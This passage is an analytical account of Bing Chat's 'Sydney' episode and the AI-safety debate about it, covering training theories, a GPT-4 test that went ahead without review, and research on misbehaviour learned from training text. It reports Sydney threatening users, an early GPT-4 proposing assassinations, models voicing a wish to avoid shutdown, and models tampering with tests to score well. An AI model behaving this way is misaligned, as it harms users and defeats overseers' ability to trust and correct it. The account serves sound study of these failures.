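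Mehdi's announcement confirmed that the model was a GPT-4, as Branwen had argued. Branwen took it as confirming his whole theory, but it did not mention RLHF. A later report that OpenAI had wanted the model to have more training fits his theory but doesn't prove it, because "more training" could mean several things. GPT-4 also may not have written every reply. Peter Salin, the founder of an AI company, suggested in The Decoder that a cheaper Turing model wrote Bing's first answers and GPT-4 the later ones. Jordi Ribas of Microsoft rejected the idea that first answers were generally worse and blamed the lack of context in users' opening questions.

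Perez and colleagues' paper also complicates the theory that Sydney behaved differently because its training left out RLHF. They found that models with more RLHF expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. On that evidence, leaving out RLHF should have made Sydney talk less about its survival. Still, a model's answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to its manners over a long chat, and OpenAI's raters were largely judging manners.

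Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested an early GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, described another version of the model, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not yet to refuse anything. It did whatever he asked. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and gave names. This model was arguably more dangerous than Bing Chat, but it was obliging, whereas Bing Chat refused requests, acted offended and told people to apologize. An early GPT-4 was therefore not inherently hostile, and training for helpfulness seems to have been enough to make it pleasant. The public evidence doesn't show whether Microsoft left that step out, as Branwen thought, or its own fine-tuning produced a different personality.

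### Playing a character

Some writers explained Bing Chat's behavior by the kind of text the model was continuing. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a base model has no fixed character. It can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, and the assistant is one voice among many. On this view, Sydney was a role that fit the text, and the model could drop it when the text changed.

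Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect* (March 2023) added another reason why a polite role might turn into its opposite. The title refers to Waluigi, the nasty double of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo argued that once a prompt has described a well-behaved character in detail, it takes little more to describe that character's evil twin. Stories are also full of broken rules and friendly people who turn out to be villains. The change should be hard to reverse, because nice behavior afterward could still come from a villain who is pretending, while a truly nice character would have no reason to act like a villain.

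Roose's transcript supports some of this. McGregor argued that Roose was in effect programming Sydney's identity with his questions, and that every reply followed from the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the way people write on the internet. He also suggested that the safety filter's stock refusals became part of the conversation, which would explain one exchange. After the filter removed the second list of destructive acts, Roose asked why the chatbot had stopped, and it wrote that it had "felt uncomfortable", as if it had made the decision itself. The model was apparently explaining a message that another program had inserted.

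Nardo's claim that the change goes only one way fits Roose's conversation less well. The chatbot quarrelled with Roose, forgave him and asked to start over, and much later it gave him sensible advice about rakes. It then went back to declaring its love, so a defender of the theory could say the search assistant was only an act. But if good behaviour counts as acting and bad behaviour as the truth, no transcript could disprove the theory. McGregor's account has a similar weakness, since "the way people write on the internet" could describe nearly any reply.

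ChatGPT also continued text and could play characters, so these abilities alone don't explain why Bing Chat behaved differently. Users who compared the two found that prompts that drew upset responses from Bing Chat didn't do so from ChatGPT. They also found that Sydney's upset responses were much the same across users, with the same wounded tone and demands for respect. Roose brought up the shadow self in his conversation, but his prompts can't explain a temperament that other users encountered in theirs. That temperament must have come from the model, its fine-tuning or the system prompt.

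So this explanation works best together with Branwen's. The idea of a character explains how a question or a web page could change Bing Chat's behaviour so quickly, and weak fine-tuning explains why it departed from the character Microsoft intended, while ChatGPT usually kept to its own.

### The missed review and OpenAI's warning

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before the public used them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said he had heard that the board found out through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

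Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI models, and the NZ Herald's version of the story carries that denial. After publication he reversed himself, and in the corrected article (Roose, 2024) he confirmed the small test flight and acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand, although approval came later. His statement doesn't settle whether the board ignored the reports, which Kokotajlo had only at second hand.

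Shaw had also said that a predecessor of the board reviewed and approved the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. If so, that review was arguably a more serious failure than the lack of one before the Indian test. The test seems to have done little harm beyond some rude messages, and it produced the evidence a reviewer would have wanted before the February launch. Either the reviewers did not receive that evidence or they did not think it important enough to delay the launch.

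Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell its nonprofit board about the test, according to a book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it when an employee asked her, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *OpenAI #16*, along with the recollection of Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the matter was "completely ignored". Microsoft's admission makes clear that the model was an early GPT-4, though the New Yorker called it an early version of ChatGPT.

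Two other disputes about safety reviews are easy to confuse with this one. Hagey also reported that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved only one. At the Musk trial in May 2026, Piedmont Exedra reported, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the Indian test and has no bearing on Sydney.

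OpenAI also had doubts about the February launch. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing to put the model into Bing without more training. The warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. The Journal relied on unnamed people, and anyone close to OpenAI had a reason to blame Microsoft. But the warning closely matches what happened, and it is consistent with the companies being both partners and competitors. The Journal also reported that OpenAI did not let most Microsoft employees see the inner workings of its technology, and that some Microsoft staff were surprised at how soon ChatGPT came out. The people preparing GPT-4 for Bing may therefore have known less about its faults than OpenAI did.

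## How AI safety writers interpreted the episode

### Whether safety research had sped up the race

Two weeks before Microsoft released Bing Chat, AI safety researchers were already arguing about ChatGPT because one of their own methods, RLHF, had helped produce it. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that work against colleagues who thought it had mostly made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

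Christiano argued that researchers learn little about the harder problems until a basic solution is running. He expected RLHF to fail when people can't tell whether an answer is good, or when a model behaves well only until misbehaving would benefit it. He wanted to study those failures in real systems. More ambitious methods, such as having models debate in front of a human judge, also build on RLHF. As for the downside, he thought RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' income, that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

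Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had taken off because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good the models already were. He said they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

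Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they first seemed to. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than humans) would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Habryka thought this money would hasten AGI several times more than the average AI investment, since much of it would go directly into building AGI.

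After Sydney appeared, Habryka returned with what he considered new evidence that RLHF had been commercially decisive. If Gwern Branwen was right that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, Bing Chat showed what a company got from the next best method, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". If Habryka was right, RLHF made chatbots more pleasant and also gave companies a reason to race to sell them. However, his argument depends on Branwen's unproven account of the training, and Microsoft went on to expand the product.

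### Altman's plan and the replies

In January, Sam Altman had said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us", as Bove reported. On 24 February, a week after Microsoft restricted Bing Chat, he explained in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* why the company still kept releasing models. He thought a gradual transition to AGI was safer than a sudden one, because society could adapt to each increasingly powerful model and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. He promised more caution as the models approached AGI, and said OpenAI would operate as if the risks threatened humanity's survival. He also supported independent audits before releases and thought the leading developers might eventually need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for training.

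In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to a promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. He argued that even harmless chatbots use up the time researchers have to learn how to control AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that they had overreacted, but if they were right, researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. He also argued that a company that believed in gradual release would wait for society to adapt to one model before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI was about to announce GPT-4 only a few months after ChatGPT.

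Alexander then made a better case for OpenAI than Altman had, arguing that a careful company might race now to gain a lead and use it to work on safety later, when the models were dangerous enough to be worth studying. He doubted the plan would work, because competitors had closed every earlier lead within months and the researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. It also relied on companies giving up profitable products at the critical moment. Still, he welcomed the promise of audits and guessed that the embarrassment over Bing had helped produce it, though he called this "total guesswork".

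Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on controlling advanced AI, had commented on a draft of Altman's statement. He praised its frankness about the risks but did not expect practice with weak systems to prepare anyone for a system that could overpower its makers. He wrote that even if companies stopped improving their models immediately, safety researchers would need many years to catch up.

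Other critics thought that Altman was taking AGI too seriously. Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, argued that the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Sydney had fundamental limitations, and that people might do better to drop the term AGI. Models released since then have considerably weakened the argument about limitations.

Sydney gives Altman's argument some support, since the release exposed a serious fault in a system that could do little damage. But Microsoft could have found the fault without a worldwide launch by reading Deepa Gupta's complaint from India.

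OpenAI has since moved further towards gradual release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company came to see its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that it had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposes an organization that could help the world slow the most advanced AI development "when needed". That phrase leaves open the question Alexander raised in 2023 of how anyone would recognize the moment to slow down. The document also describes the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher, which could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

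### Sydney as a sign of future danger

Evan Hubinger's post of 15 February mainly criticised the companies for carelessness. He was surprised at how badly they had fine-tuned the model, given that many of its failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. One reader replied that Bing Chat was ready for release in the ordinary sense, because people found it useful and it was unlikely to cause an accident. Another said that a limited preview exists to find such faults. Neither reply answers Hubinger's complaint, since a product can be harmless and still behave in ways its makers didn't foresee.

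Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had written at length about how AI might defeat humanity. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was the first sign of this and answered "yes and no". He had warned about systems that develop their own goals through ambitious trial-and-error training, and he doubted that Bing Chat's training left much room for that. He thought it was more likely acting out a kind of story it had seen before. He also thought Microsoft might easily fix the behaviour, and he saw no risk of a global catastrophe from the chatbot itself.

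His reason for the "yes" was that companies were building ever larger "digital brains" and nobody outside them could confidently explain why Sydney had threatened people. If developers continued this way, he expected them to eventually build systems that could defeat humanity, without knowing what those systems were aiming for. He also warned that a quick fix might be falsely reassuring, because changing what a model does is much easier than understanding the model. This was probably the most careful reading of the episode at the time, and it doesn't depend on whether Sydney's threats meant anything.

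Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was less cautious. He told Time magazine that Sydney was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". He was predicting where the technology was heading, so a polite chatbot built the same way would have worried him too. Sydney's rudeness is only weak evidence for his prediction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for two decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, also thought current chatbots were not dangerous. In a February interview with the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, published as *Full Transcript*, he put the danger from ChatGPT at "zero" because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. He worried instead about the money its success was attracting. He said most of it would be wasted, but even 1% of $10 billion could achieve a lot. He hoped progress would stall and ten years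 of disappointment would follow, but he did not expect it.

Zvi Mowshowitz brought these concerns together in *AI #1*. He blamed the launch on a determination to get the product out first, whatever the consequences, and found it discouraging that companies would race like this for a search engine when the rewards for AGI would be so much greater. However, people who take risks with a chatbot may be more careful with something they fear. Mowshowitz partly acknowledged this weakness in his argument, guessing that the companies had asked themselves what was the worst that could happen and correctly answered "not much". The unreviewed GPT-4 test in India is stronger evidence for his view, because it shows a safety procedure failing and not just a company in a hurry.

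### The sceptics

Many readers thought the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Mike Solana, writing in Pirate Wires (2023), accepted that Kevin Roose's transcript was authentic but called the article "dishonest in its framing and execution". He cited the widespread belief that the chatbot had named itself Sydney as an example of the general confusion. Mowshowitz, despite his fear of AI, largely agreed with Solana about Roose. The chatbot had been asked to describe its shadow self, and he thought the description it gave was a very good response. He joked that Roose had drawn the chatbot out by pretending to be a friend, exactly as reporters do with human sources.

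John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the most precise version of this objection in reply to Hubinger. He argued that what a language model writes need not correspond to anything it is computing, so the sentence "My rules are more important than not harming you" does not show that the model has rules or would hurt anyone to protect them. He would call an output misaligned if it caused harm or if the model had optimized it to cause harm, such as a message that drove someone to suicide. He thought most of Hubinger's examples were only a dramatic show of misalignment.

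Hubinger answered that he had meant misaligned with what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted, and no search company wants its product to threaten customers. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the meaning of "misaligned". Other replies pointed out that if developers connect a model to software that carries out its written plans, a model playing a murderer may do much the same things as one that wants to murder. One commenter thought the threats were probably empty but objected to Wentworth's certainty, since nobody had a reliable way to tell a made-up statement from a plan. Wentworth's argument holds well for a chatbot that could only search and write, but it gets weaker as companies give models more ways to act.

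Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, was more concerned with recklessness than with Sydney's inner life. In *Why* is *Bing so reckless?* (2023), he criticized early praise of the product in the New York Times and said that journalists should ask whether a new system's guardrails were adequate and whether anyone had investigated them thoroughly. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, he drew up a timeline that began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, about 16 hours after its release, because users had got it to make racist remarks. It also included the Responsible AI Standard that Microsoft published in June 2022. On this view, the company had both the experience and the written rules to avoid what happened. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told the Associated Press that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft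 to treat the failures as just a matter of tone.

Simon Willison was more worried about false information. He wrote that a search engine that invented financial figures was "pretty much a worst-case scenario" for the technology, and he wasn't sure that the current models could do the job at all. Willison (2023) also quoted Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, who complained that Microsoft was giving a "superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company. Edwards also thought it was manipulative to let people believe that the chatbot had feelings.

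Ben Thompson also covered the errors at first, but after talking to Sydney he wrote in Stratechery that the focus on facts was "missing the point". As a user, Mowshowitz agreed with Willison, because he could restart a rude chat but would have to check every fact. He cited a test in which Bing Chat made errors in seven of its 15 answers to questions about the news. No one has shown that it made threats nearly that often. Thompson's point is still fair, because people had known for months that chatbots made things up, but a search engine that appeared to hold grudges was new.

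### The argument over warning shots

In debates about AI safety, a warning shot is an AI failure that does little harm but persuades people that a larger danger is real. Mowshowitz hoped that Bing Chat might be one. His great fear was that AI would seem to work well until it was too powerful to stop, so a system that frightened ordinary people while it was still weak could be close to the best case. But he also saw that companies might add superficial precautions that hid the next warning, or learn that a bad launch costs very little. Microsoft's share price fell from $272 on 14 February to $258 three days later, but it was still up 11% for the month.

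Branwen rejected the whole idea of a warning shot, arguing in a 2024 comment that it is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He reasoned that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who doubts the danger can call the same event a minor bug that the company soon patched. A promise to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot is therefore circular, because people will only call an event a warning shot if it convinces them. His *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* lists a 2024 essay, *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, among the material on Sydney.

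Others answered that some events had clearly changed public opinion, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Branwen replied that nobody died there, that at least eight more serious nuclear accidents caused much less reaction, and that people had picked out Three Mile Island as a warning after seeing the response to it.

He is right about how people use the term, but they could avoid the circular reasoning by saying beforehand what would change their minds. One commenter came close to doing so, arguing that a dangerous AI must be both misaligned and capable of serious harm. Since everyone already knew that models could be misaligned, the warning would come when a model showed it could cause such harm. Sydney was not a warning shot by that standard, and it was at most a partial one by Mowshowitz's, which was whether it frightened people into acting.

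The episode prompted new calls to regulate AI. In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited Roose's conversation when he urged the US Senate to adopt stronger rules. By then, senators had also seen ChatGPT's growth and the release of GPT-4, so it is hard to say how much difference Sydney made. Mowshowitz had expected little from such calls because he thought any rules lawmakers passed would probably miss the real problem.

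### Sydney in later models

In February 2023, Branwen also made a testable prediction that every article, tweet and screenshot about Sydney would end up in the training data of future models, which would learn the persona from it. Microsoft could remove the name from its own data, but other companies would still train on the web.

The clearest case came on 2 August 2024, when a Twitter user called xlr8harder showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Kevin Roose. Meta had no part in Bing Chat, so the model had presumably learned the character from text about it. This confirms the first half of the prediction, but it doesn't show that the persona appears without being prompted, because a base model can imitate almost anyone described in its training data.

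Later that month, Roose wrote a column about finished chatbot assistants that seemed to treat him as a threat because of his reporting on Sydney. He described trying to improve his reputation with them and told them, "I come in peace." But a chatbot trained on many articles linking Roose with Sydney's downfall may be repeating what it learned about him, without having taken on Sydney's character.

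Branwen reported more general echoes of Sydney in 2024, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and in Microsoft Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat. In February 2024 users wrote prompts that got Copilot to threaten people, and many thought that Sydney had returned. This is weak evidence that a newer model had picked up the behavior from training on text about Sydney, because the original model reportedly remained available through Copilot's creative mode until that August, and users may have been talking to it.

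Researchers have since tested the general idea under controlled conditions, though with text about AI misbehaviour in general rather than about Sydney. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating at a task. The documents did not show how to do it. They trained other models on documents that described Claude as never doing it. The first group became more sycophantic and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind companies give their assistants removed the most serious behaviour.

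In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, reducing the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them. The researchers added large amounts of such text to the training data of fairly small models, so the result doesn't show how much a few thousand articles about Sydney would affect a much larger one.
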